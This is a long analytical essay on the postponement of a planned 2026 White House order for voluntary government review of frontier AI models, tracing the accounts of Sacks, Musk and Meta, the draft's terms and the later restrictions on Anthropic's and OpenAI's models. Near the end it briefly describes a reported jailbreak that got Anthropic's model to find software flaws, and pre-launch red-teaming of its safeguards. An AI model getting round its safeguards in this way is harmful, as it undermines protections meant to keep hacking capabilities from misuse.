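The episode counts less against Semafor's report than it first appears to. Hassett said only that the White House was "studying, possibly" an order, and he dropped the comparison within a week. Semafor's sources were talking about officials at the council, who may not have shared their director's views. His backtracking also suggests that resistance to formal regulation was strong inside the White House, since the chief of staff and Sacks both moved to correct him.

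### Three camps

In late May two senior White House officials told Politico that the president's staff had split into three camps over AI. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* (2026) reproduces much of what they said.

Sacks wanted fewer rules so that American companies could stay ahead of China. One of the officials called Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, "AI hawks". They worried that rivals could exploit models like Mythos, and wanted tighter restrictions on those models. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position, favouring a voluntary scheme much like the one in the May order. The second official said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was also in the middle, trying both to satisfy the industry and to protect the government.

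Sacks and Hegseth disliked the May order for opposite reasons. According to the second official, Hegseth thought it did not go far enough. Mitchell's sources said in early May that some officials wanted companies to submit models for review as a condition of winning government contracts. A source told Axios that some people were still pushing for a mandatory scheme during the June negotiations.

But the hawks are unlikely to have stopped the signing. Trump complained that the order might hold American companies back, which is the opposite of Hegseth's objection. WIRED also reports that the Pentagon played a minor role in the drafting, and that Michael cared more about getting the Pentagon early access to new models.

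The description of the camps comes from two people, at least one of whom clearly preferred the middle camp. The first official defended the order at length, insisted that it had been postponed and not cancelled, and thought Trump might yet approve it with a few clauses changed. People often describe their own position as the moderate one. The same official said that every company had agreed to abide by the scheme, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' request for a 14-day review window. An official who knew Wiles's views described her as "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road".

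If the description is roughly right, two of the three camps wanted at least as much oversight as the May order provided, and a man who no longer worked in the White House led the third. The number of senior officials in each camp would not have predicted the postponement, so their division mattered mainly because Trump was inclined to side with the smallest group.

The way the White House drafted the order may have made a late reversal easier. According to TechCentral.ie, the lawyer for Cairncross's office asked AI company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements before meeting with them. The order also skipped the inter-agency process, in which departments normally see a draft and can object before it reaches the president. Kahn, however, describes several departments negotiating over the language for weeks. Some departments probably took part informally while others saw little.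 An official who dislikes a draft and has had no formal chance to object has a good reason to go straight to the president, or to help someone else do so.

### Treasury, Commerce or the intelligence agencies

Officials were also arguing about who should run the scheme. Even those who agreed on how strict the reviews should be could disagree on who should carry them out.

CAISI, the testing office, is part of the Commerce Department. In the days before Trump's mid-May trip to China, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported a sharp split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. One person called it a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Cairncross's office had proposed a large evaluation centre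 under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. That article's description of the draft order differs from other reports of the text, so its details may be unreliable.

Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see American safety testing as a weapon. But one person told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had themselves pushed for the intelligence community to lead the reviews, which is some evidence against the first argument.

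The choice also mattered to the public. Görgen points out that the FDA's evaluations are public and that people can challenge its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies classify their work by default. A company might prefer the secrecy, but it would make the test results much harder for outsiders to learn.

The May order mostly favoured the security side, since it gave the National Security Agency the final say on which models the scheme covered. Days after CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May, its staff were told, without explanation, to take the page down, a source told Axios. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played little part in the order, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models, two people told WIRED.

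Treasury's role caused a separate argument. The order put Bessent's department in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws, work that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST would normally lead. A person in the technology industry asked Axios what substantive expertise Treasury had in the area. Bessent had also fallen out with Cairncross, the cyber director. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, and that the two men disagreed over their responsibilities. By June Cairncross believed that Treasury had become too involved.

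Both Bessent and Cairncross wanted an order signed, so their quarrel gave neither of them a reason to ask Trump to cancel it. The June order is also good evidence that Trump did not reject the May text over the choice of agencies. Treasury still leads the clearinghouse, and the cyber director and the Defense and Homeland Security departments have consulting roles, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. If Trump had objected to the lead agency in May, his aides would have had to change it.

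These quarrels probably slowed the White House down. On 7 May Mitchell's sources expected Trump to sign one or more AI orders within two weeks. Six days later Axios reported that disagreements among officials and preparations for the China trip were delaying the orders. Officials were still settling details on the day the invitations went out.

### The chief executives who could not come

A more mundane explanation for the postponement was the short notice. Four people familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several leading chief executives could not attend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been expected to send less senior executives instead. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, names the absent leaders as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg.

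Other reporters heard similar accounts. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites four people on the postponement, some of whom mentioned that several chief executives could not make it, but adds that the reason was not entirely clear. Two people told NBC News that a list of invited names had begun to circulate only on Wednesday afternoon and that several of those invited could not come. NBC does not report that they blamed the absences for the delay. The three groups of sources may overlap, since only a limited number of people were organising the event.

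Nextgov first published its story without Trump's criticism of the order and added it later, so at least some of the people who mentioned absences may have been explaining the postponement before they had heard his reasons. Knowing that executives would be missing, they could easily have assumed that this was why the event was called off. Even people inside the government seem to have been guessing. One official told Axios that the cause "could be CEOs, or egos in general".

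The absences are weak evidence of what the companies thought of the order. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it but were going to send deputies. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that several chief executives who could not attend signalled support. Zuckerberg's absence is therefore poor evidence that he opposed the order. The simplest explanation is that the executives were too busy to cross the country at a day's notice.

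### What each cause can explain

Missing guests could easily have led the White House to move the ceremony. It had planned a picture of Trump surrounded by the heads of the AI companies, and their deputies would have been a disappointing substitute. The email promising guests details of a future date also reads like a scheduling message.

But absences cannot explain Trump's complaint that the order might be a "blocker". If attendance had been the only problem, the White House could have rescheduled the signing and kept the text. Instead, officials spent the following week and a half trying to persuade Trump, and cut the review window by two thirds. He then signed the June order without a ceremony, as Fortune (2026) reports, so he did not need an audience of chief executives to approve the policy.

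Trump might have criticised the text to avoid admitting that people had turned down his invitation. That would explain his remarks on Thursday morning but not the later negotiations. The absences more plausibly made it easier for him to call off the event. It would have been more awkward to cancel on five of the most powerful people in the industry as they waited outside the Oval Office than it was to cancel on their deputies. None of the sources makes this argument, but it is consistent with the account of Politico's four sources, who said the absences were part of the cause.

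The staff divisions better explain why the order was vulnerable than why it failed on that particular day. Officials had been arguing for weeks, but the White House still scheduled the signing. Hassett's interview was already two weeks old. Something else must have changed between the invitations on Wednesday and the announcement on Thursday morning. Sacks's conversation with Trump is the best-supported explanation, and it would have had more effect on a president who already disliked regulation and whose advisers disagreed about the order.

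Most of these causes are compatible, and some probably contributed to others. Weeks of argument over the agencies and the review window led the White House to invite people at the last minute, which kept some of the chief executives away. The same arguments gave Sacks a chance to intervene on Wednesday night, when the terms should already have been final. Accelerationists at the council or in Vance's office could have encouraged or supported him, even if he placed the call on his own.

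The sources conflict over which cause mattered most. The idea that an industry campaign found allies on the staff has the least detail behind it. Semafor names no staffer, gives no dates for the approaches and does not report what Musk asked anyone to do.

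## What Trump, Musk, Meta and Sacks said on the record

Trump explained the postponement twice, to reporters on Thursday 21 May and to Politico the next morning. By the end of that day, Musk and Meta had both disputed the Post's story. Sacks did not respond when Politico asked him for comment on Thursday, but he wrote on X about the revised order on 2 June. Trump, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks know first-hand when they talked, which few of the unnamed sources could, but they also had the strongest reasons to care how the story was told.

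### Trump in the Oval Office, 21 May

Trump gave his first explanation at an Oval Office event with supermarket executives to celebrate the end of a Biden-era rule on refrigerants. When he took questions afterwards, a reporter asked why he had postponed that day's AI order, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Announces New EPA Rules on Refrigerants* (2026). The news had evidently reached the press before Trump confirmed it.

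Trump replied that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He began to say what the order got in the way of, but broke off and said that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to endanger that lead. He said AI was also creating a lot of jobs, and added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker". The next question was whether he had discussed AI safeguards with President Xi in China the week before. Trump said he had, then returned to the order unprompted and said he had postponed the signing "because I didn't like what I was seeing".

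Neither answer identifies a clause, an agency or a number of days. Trump also did not mention talking to anyone about the order, though nobody asked him. Earlier at the same event, he quoted a friend in the grocery business who "called me up" to complain that the new refrigeration equipment didn't work. So he does not generally mind admitting that a businessman's call informed his view of a regulation. On AI, he spoke as though the judgement was entirely his own. Perhaps it was, or perhaps he thought acknowledging a call from Musk would cause more trouble than acknowledging one from a grocer.

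The occasion may have mattered too. Trump boasted that his administration was removing 43 or 44 regulations for every new one, and Hassett, who had compared the AI plan to drug approval two weeks earlier, stood up to praise the savings. A few hours later Trump was supposed to sign an order that critics called the start of a new regulatory system. The White House had scheduled both events, so his staff presumably saw no contradiction. But his remarks on AI fit everything else he said that morning, which makes it easier to believe he meant them.

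Trump used the word "postponed" in both answers and said he wanted to make sure the order would not be a blocker. He seems to have expected another draft. Nothing he said on Thursday morning supports the claim that he had abandoned the order. The instruction to staff that the Post's source described would have come several hours later.

### Trump to Politico, 22 May

On Friday morning Trump told Burns and colleagues that he had "many" concerns about the draft. When they asked whether any technology executives had expressed qualms about it, he said, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself."

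This is the closest Trump came to publicly acknowledging that someone had lobbied him. He didn't say no, and since the question was about executives, "hearing concerns" most naturally means that some of them had complained to him directly or through his staff. But he did not name anyone or say when he heard the concerns. Every call the newspapers reported had taken place by Friday morning, so his answer is consistent with all their accounts.

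Trump's admission that he had heard concerns is more credible than his claim, in the same sentence, that he had seen the problems himself. The admission did nothing for him politically, but he had an obvious reason to stress the claim, because the Post had just portrayed him as a president whose mind rich donors could change in a morning. Kahn pointed out the same day that much of Trump's own movement favoured AI regulation, so the portrayal could hurt him with his supporters as well as his opponents.

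He also said he did not want to approve anything "until it's done properly". That is milder than the instruction he reportedly gave his staff the afternoon before, and it sounds as if he had rejected one draft rather than given up on the idea.

### Musk's denial

The Post published its story on Thursday, and Musk had replied on X by Friday 22 May, when a news agency wrote the article that The Jakarta Post later printed. Musk called the report false and added, "I still don't know what was in that executive order". He also said that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign".

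Musk's "false" could refer to any part of a long article, much of which was about other people. He was presumably denying that he had helped persuade Trump not to sign. His other two statements are more specific, so readers can check them against other evidence.

The word "still" extends Musk's claim of ignorance to the time he wrote the post, after he had talked to Trump. The Post's later summary of his reply, in *Silicon override*, loses this point by quoting him as saying that he "didn't know what was in the order". If Musk meant "still" literally, he and Trump either did not discuss the order or discussed it so vaguely that he learned nothing about its terms. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of three people who told the Post that technology leaders, including Musk, had warned Trump about the vetting system. Both could be true, though, because a person can object to the government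 vetting AI models without having read a particular plan for it.

A little circumstantial evidence supports Musk's account. xAI is not on the list of companies invited to the signing or among the published examples of companies that officials briefed on Tuesday. But both lists may be incomplete, and somebody as well connected as Musk did not need an official briefing. His account of what he knew is also nearly impossible for anyone else to disprove.

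Musk's claim about timing is much easier to check. Trump or anyone who had been in the room could have contradicted it, and Musk's willingness to take that risk counts somewhat in his favour. The risk was fairly small, though, because Trump had no reason to embarrass a major donor just to confirm that the donor had influenced him.

Taken literally, Musk's statement means that he and Trump did not speak shortly before the decision. It could also mean only that they had not spoken *about the order* before the decision. The literal reading contradicts Axios, which reported that the two spoke between Wednesday night and Thursday morning but did not report what they discussed. If they discussed something else, such as SpaceX's government contracts, Axios would be right and Musk's statement would only be carelessly worded.

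Musk did not say in his post whether he opposed the order or what he told Trump when they did speak. His "This is false" was a reply to the Post, so it would be a stretch to read it as also denying Semafor's report that he had appealed to sympathetic officials.

Musk had good reasons to want his name out of the story, whether or not it was accurate. He had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Having killed a voluntary testing scheme that would have covered a company he runs would look bad. But if he had nothing to do with it, the same history would explain why the report annoyed him enough to answer it.

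### Meta's denial

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the White House had cancelled the event. The agency article written on Friday 22 May includes the company's denial.

The Jakarta Post paraphrases Meta slightly differently, as saying that the conversation came after the order "was rescinded". Trump never signed the order, so he could not have rescinded it, and the word is probably a loose description of the cancelled signing. Stone's reference to the event makes it unlikely that Meta meant Trump had already given up on the order altogether. If Meta had meant that, its denial would also cover the shelving and would contradict the Post's source, who put the call before Trump's instruction to his staff.

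Meta claimed less than Musk did. It did not say that Zuckerberg was unaware of what was in the order, and few people would have believed that, since the White House had invited him to the signing and Meta was planning to send a more junior executive. Meta also did not say what Zuckerberg told Trump. It could truthfully have issued the same denial whether he had spent the afternoon arguing against the order or had called about something else.

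Stone was not on the call, so his statement is second-hand and must have relied on Zuckerberg or his staff. But a large company can look up when its chief executive was on the phone, and a spokesman who gets this wrong has to correct it in public, so Stone probably asked before making the statement.

Zuckerberg had no need to hide that he talked to Trump about AI policy, since he sits on the president's science and technology council, whose members are there to give advice. Avoiding blame for the cancellation mattered more to Meta, because it would have to deal with officials who had worked on the order for weeks, were angry, and would probably write the next version.

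### How the denials fit the other evidence

In their denials, Musk and Zuckerberg (or their companies) both volunteered that each man had spoken to Trump around the time of the decision, though a flat denial would have been more convenient. This is the best-established fact about their part in the affair, because it no longer depends on unnamed sources.

Neither gives an hour. "After" could mean ten minutes later or late that evening, and only the Post's source puts the calls in the afternoon. *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) had reported the postponement by 1.26 p.m. on Thursday, so any later call came after Trump's announcement, and the dispute is about the hours before it.

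Musk and Meta were both replying to the Post rather than Axios, even though the Post's afternoon timing agrees with theirs and Axios's does not. They were probably reacting to the Post's opening sentences. Mickle's later account in *The New York Times* conflicts with Meta's denial but not with Musk's, since it does not mention Musk. Mickle gave Trump's call to Zuckerberg as part of the reason the signing was cancelled, which only makes sense if the call came beforehand.

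Musk and Meta give the same account, but their agreement is weaker evidence than usual because both have the same motive for giving that account. Whoever answered second could also see how the other had framed the reply.

Neither Musk's denial nor Meta's covers the shelving of the May order, or any influence Musk and Zuckerberg may have had on the version Trump signed in June. Musk or Meta would have to describe what the two men said on the calls to rule that out.

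### Sacks before and after his reported call

Sacks, whom the news reports blamed most, said the least about it at the time. He did not reply when Cai and colleagues asked him for comment.

Sacks had already made his general view public earlier in May on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. He said that concerns about models as powerful as Mythos were legitimate and that the country needed defences against them. But he called government approval before release a solution to "a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already holding such models back. The Jakarta Post quotes him accusing "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build a permanent new bureaucracy in Washington.

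Anyone at the White House who had heard the podcast should have been less surprised by what happened on Thursday. But Sacks was attacking approvals, and the draft contained a clause against mandatory licensing, so he could have said all this on air and still honestly told the drafters that he could accept a voluntary scheme. The podcast makes it more likely that he objected to the order, but it doesn't show when he called Trump or whether he misled anyone.

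Sacks praised the June order on X on 2 June, the day Trump signed it. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) quotes him calling the cut in the review window from 90 days to 30 a "game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

This is the best on-record evidence of what Sacks disliked about the May order. It matches the Post's report that he had asked the drafters for a shorter window, which makes that part of the anonymously sourced reporting more credible. It does not establish that the window was what he raised with Trump on 21 May. He also had a reason to emphasise the window afterwards, because if shortening it was the decisive change, his intervention had improved the order rather than wrecked it.

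NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media, reproduces more of the post in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Sacks was endorsing a statement by the White House science office that accused *The New York Times* of misrepresenting the order as oversight of all new models. He said the office's description was "completely consistent with the discussions that I have participated in". He said the participants had agreed that the order should apply only to models with a big jump in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, not to routine updates.

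Sacks did not say which discussions he meant. He could have meant his briefings in May, his conversation with Trump, or the White House meeting on Monday 1 June, which he joined by phone, according to WIRED. The meeting is the most likely, since it took place the day before and dealt with the text he was praising. His post confirms that he helped shape the policy, but not that he called Trump on 21 May.

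Sacks's statement isn't a denial either. Musk and Meta each took about a day to reject a story that gave them a smaller role. Sacks was accused of something much more damaging, approving the order and then going behind his colleagues' backs, and he passed up a good opportunity to respond. That is evidence that the accusation was broadly true, but only slight evidence, because he had other reasons to keep quiet. Wiles and Bessent had just agreed to a version he liked, and the science office he was quoting belongs to Kratsios, one of the officials who had briefed him in May. Reopening the argument would have gained him nothing, and presidents tend to confide less in advisers who disclose their private conversations.

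### Records that could settle the timing

The Post, Axios and Politico either attribute their accounts of the calls to people or give no source, and none cites a phone log or a message. Such records could resolve most of the disagreement about Thursday.

| Record | Who would have it | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard logs and the president's daily diary | The White House, and later the National Archives | When a call took place and how long it lasted | Calls on mobile phones may be missing |
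| Call histories on the men's own phones | Trump, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sacks and their phone companies | The time of each call and who placed it | A phone company's call records would not list a call made through an app such as Signal |
| Messages between White House aides | The White House | When Trump told his staff to cancel, and what he told them that afternoon | Trump may have made up his mind earlier |
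| The cancellation email | The White House and every guest | The latest time at which Trump could have decided | No information about the calls |
| Sworn testimony | Trump, the callers and anyone who listened in | What each man argued and how Trump responded | Faulty memories, and claims that the conversations are privileged |

Official call logs can be incomplete. The White House logs for 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the Capitol, list no calls to or from Trump for more than seven hours, although he talked to several people by phone in that time. If Musk or Zuckerberg called Trump on a mobile phone in May 2026, the logs might not show it, so an empty log would be weak evidence that they didn't speak.

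The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes the records of a president's official work public property and requires him to preserve them. The public cannot request them until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034 if he serves out his term. He can restrict some records for up to twelve years, including confidential advice from his advisers, which might well cover a call from Sacks. Congress or a court could try to get them sooner with a subpoena. Any of this depends on the records surviving, and The New Republic reports that a federal judge issued an emergency order to stop Trump from destroying records and ruled that he must comply with the act.

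The act does not apply to private citizens' phones, so Musk and Zuckerberg could each publish the time of his call without waiting for the White House, a judge or Congress.

That would test Meta's denial better than Musk's. Stone described the timing of Zuckerberg's call relative to the cancellation of the event, and the guests still have a timestamped cancellation email. Musk described the timing of his call relative to Trump's decision not to sign, which Trump made in private and may not have told anyone about at the time. If Musk's phone showed a call at eleven that morning, he could still say that the president had already decided. The best check on that would be the first message in which an aide passed on Trump's instruction to cancel.

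## The objections put to Trump, tested against the draft and later events

Even without phone records, readers can check whether the objections that Sacks and the others reportedly made to Trump fit the draft, and whether what Sacks feared came true. The draft leaked within days, the Post and Politico both reported the objections, and in June the government restricted models from two of the companies it had invited to the signing.

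### What the draft contained

Most of the argument was about Section 3 of the draft, which Gizmodo printed in full. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Only cyber capabilities counted, so a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not have been covered.

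The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 90 days, under rules protecting the developer's secrets. It could also work with officials to select "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The draft did not define these partners, but their job was to make critical infrastructure more secure. Another section mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models.

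In the draft, the 90 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though most coverage, including the Post's, described them as ending with public release. The Washington Times (2026) noticed that the government would see the model before even these partners did. The public could therefore have waited longer than 90 days, since the partners' period of exclusive access would have followed the government's preview. But 90 days was a maximum, and the clause described what developers "would be able to" do, which suggests that a developer could have offered a week.

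The draft put the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws in a separate section, with a 30-day deadline. The clearinghouse would have coordinated the search for flaws, checked that they were real and decided which patches were most urgent. None of the reports mentions Sacks objecting to it.

On 20 May Mitchell reported, citing sources familiar with the draft, that it put off deciding what to do if the tests showed a model was dangerous. The text gave officials no power to block a release and set no penalty for a developer that ignored them.

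### From voluntary to compulsory

Sacks and the technology leaders warned Trump that a nominally voluntary scheme could become de facto licensing, according to the sources in *Silicon override*. The drafters had already answered this in Section 3(c), which barred any reading of the section as authorising a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The clause was a good answer to anyone who thought the order itself created a licence, but a weaker one to Sacks's worry. It governed only how officials could interpret that section, so it did not stop them from restricting a model under some other law. The order also ended with a standard statement that it created no rights anyone could enforce against the government, so a company that felt forced to take part could not have relied on the clause to sue.

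A voluntary review could become hard to refuse without any breach of Section 3(c). If the largest developers all submitted their models, banks and hospitals might start asking whether a new model had been tested, and a developer that skipped the tests would look careless. Agencies might then buy only reviewed models, which Mitchell's sources said some officials already wanted in early May.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought the order was worth its drawbacks, accepted that a voluntary programme can become a template for a compulsory one. They also warned that if officials help choose which trusted partners get a powerful model first, using a secret test, they can favour some companies over others without compelling anyone. A bank left out would be less prepared for attacks than a competitor that was included.

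Lawyers also replied to Sacks that the president could not have imposed licensing this way even if he had wanted to. Two weeks before the planned signing, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make vetting mandatory. (Dean Ball is a former White House AI adviser.) Just Security made the same point about the June order, which kept the clause word for word. It argued that a real permit system would need a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one that lacked it. This is persuasive about formal licensing, but de facto licensing is harder for a court to stop, because a company that gives in to pressure often does not want to sue.

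### A major model and two small updates

Sacks also told Trump that the order could slow incremental updates, a senior administration official told the Post. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that companies only had to share models *up to* 90 days in advance and that the order would not delay minor updates.

The draft contains no clause about updates. A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose a developer finishes a major model on 1 March, the National Security Agency decides it is covered, and the developer gives the government the full 90 days. Trusted partners get the model on 30 May. If they have it to themselves for four weeks (the draft sets no period), the public gets it on 27 June.

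The developer then plans two updates, each released to everybody on the same day. The 1 August update makes the model cheaper to run and doesn't change its hacking ability. The 1 October update makes it better at programming and slightly better at finding flaws in software.

| Release | If officials treat an update as the same model | If every version above the threshold is a covered model |
|---|---|---|
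| Major model, finished 1 March | Government access from 1 March, partners on 30 May, public on 27 June | The same |
| Cheaper version, 1 August | No new review | Government access from as early as 3 May |
| Better programmer, 1 October | No new review, unless officials think the improvement makes it a new model | Government access from as early as 3 July |

On the stricter reading, a developer that used the full window would have to hand over its August update on 3 May, when the government was still testing the original and no partner had seen it. That would be absurd for a company that updates its models every couple of months. The officials clearly did not intend this, but Sacks was right that the text did not rule it out. The cheaper version would be as good at hacking as the original, so it would still exceed any threshold for hacking ability.

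The officials' point about "up to" 90 days weakens Sacks's objection about updates only if the developer chooses the number of days. The draft suggests that the developer would, and a developer could also decline to submit an update. But if the pressure to take part was as strong as Sacks feared, declining would have been difficult. His objection about updates therefore depends largely on his objection about licensing.

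Adding a sentence to the draft to exempt updates that did not substantially improve a model's cyber capabilities would have dealt with most of this. A shorter window would also have helped. With the 14 days some in the industry wanted, the public in the example would get the major model on 12 April, 76 days sooner.

### What a later president could do with it

Sacks also warned that a future administration could abuse the review system, and pointed to the AI rules that President Biden introduced. White House officials answered that the order would not bind future administrations.

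The order would not bind a later president, but that is weak reassurance, because he could cancel its clause against licensing and keep the rest, including the secret tests, the staff who ran them and companies used to submitting their models. The officials would have done better to reply that a president who wanted compulsory reviews could try to order them whether or not Trump had signed anything. He would face the same legal obstacles either way, and an existing scheme would only save him some time.

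The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, has explained this worry more fully. If a developer can earn nothing from a model until the government approves it, officials can demand concessions in return. The early demands might serve the public, but later ones could restrict free speech. This argument assumes that companies need approval, which the May order did not require.

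Biden's record is a weak example of the danger. According to The Jakarta Post, his 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government and otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments. In August 2026 the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that Biden's requirements were small compared with what Trump's officials had since assembled. It gave a hypothetical case in which the government secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. The case involves the same power that worried Sacks, but held by a different president.

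### The lead over China

Trump repeated only one of the objections in public, that the order might endanger the American lead over China. Sacks had told him that reviews would slow innovation and that the United States could lose the race as a result. But some administration officials had argued to the Post that without reviews, China could manipulate the new models to attack the United States.

Sacks worried about which country would have the best AI, while the officials worried about whether American networks could withstand it. Both dangers grow as Chinese developers catch up, because a delay then does more harm and unpatched flaws matter sooner. Trump had to decide how much delay the extra security was worth, and nobody reported that he heard an estimate of the delay or of the security benefit.

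Frazier and Rozenshtein called a 90-day window "a real cost in a fast-moving race" and thought a person could sincerely believe that it would compound. Most of it probably would not, because a developer can work on its next model while the government tests the last one, and its own researchers can use the finished model in the meantime. If every release is 90 days late, the public stays 90 days behind, and the gap grows only to the extent that a company needs the income or user feedback from one model to build the next.

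A shortage of testers might have been a bigger problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who counted six model releases in a recent three-month period. If all six developers had used the full window, the agencies would have had about six models under test at any time. If the agencies had fallen behind, companies that wanted a result before release would have had to wait, and the 90-day maximum could have become the normal delay.

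### Companies that were already holding back

Two of the people who spoke to Cai and colleagues said Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government. On his podcast earlier in May, Sacks had argued that Anthropic and others were withholding models like Mythos from the public without being ordered to.

Sacks's argument about Anthropic and Mythos was a fair description of April, but it was already going out of date when he made it. A company's restraint lasts only as long as it chooses, and depends on what its competitors do. The public could already use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had caught up with Mythos by early May. By 12 June, Anthropic itself had publicly released Fable 5, a very capable model with safeguards against misuse in hacking.

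If the companies were already sharing their models and holding back the dangerous ones, the order would have changed little, so it was less likely to have slowed them down much. Sacks could have reconciled the two claims by saying that informal cooperation takes days and a 90-day scheme takes months. His request for a shorter window suggests he had something like this in mind.

### Who objected and who did not

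The Jakarta Post, citing The Information and other media, says technology companies proposed the 14-day window, but none of the reports names a company that asked for it.

Anyone who asks for 14 days has accepted that the government may look at the model first. Two weeks is enough for experienced evaluators to run standard tests, but it leaves little time to find flaws in widely used software and get the patches to hospitals and banks. The 14-day proposal would have kept the testing but lost much of the head start for defenders, which was the drafters' main purpose.

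Cai and colleagues described the industry's reaction as mixed. OpenAI supported the outline of the order, and Anthropic had indicated support too. OpenAI's later policy paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, called the signed version "an important step forward". In June, Anthropic asked for more than the May order offered, saying the government should have the power to block unsafe releases under a process that Congress would write into law.

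Axios found technology companies broadly supportive of testing but unsure about details, such as which models would take part. One source wondered whether a company that gave the government a model for up to 90 days could still share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The draft did not address this. If an ally counted as one of the "other trusted partners", it would have had to wait for access. That would have been awkward for Anthropic, which had the UK's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

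The reports give detailed objections only from Sacks. The Post's sources attributed a general warning about slower development to Musk and Zuckerberg, and neither man has published a criticism of any clause. Judging by their public statements, the two developers with the most at stake sided with the government, although much of the coverage described a fight between the government and the AI industry.

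### Anthropic loses two models

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, Anthropic received a government letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

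The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that an American company had reported to senior officials. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the company was "apparently" Amazon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that publicly available models could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from a company whose product had just gone offline, but the letter gave no details of the security concern, so there was little official evidence to check it against.

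Anthropic also said that in the weeks before the launch it had worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. By that account, it had voluntarily done much of what the May order would have invited it to do, but the government still forced it to withdraw the model.

Lutnick's letter relied on export law, not an executive order. Mayer Brown identifies its legal grounds as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Neither had been used this way before. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that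 power. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules "a strained fit". One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, went to court to overturn the directive.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. He relaxed the rest on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after it went offline. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

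### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI had an easier time. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and thought it might have to release the model in stages, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It did not expect to need government approval for each customer, or to start with only about 20.

The request for a staged release came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information. The heads of those offices, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, were among the officials who had briefed Sacks on the May order. Lutnick then discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI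 to limit next model release* (2026).

Two days later OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners. Fortune noted that the company described its limits as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release after CAISI did more testing and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions.

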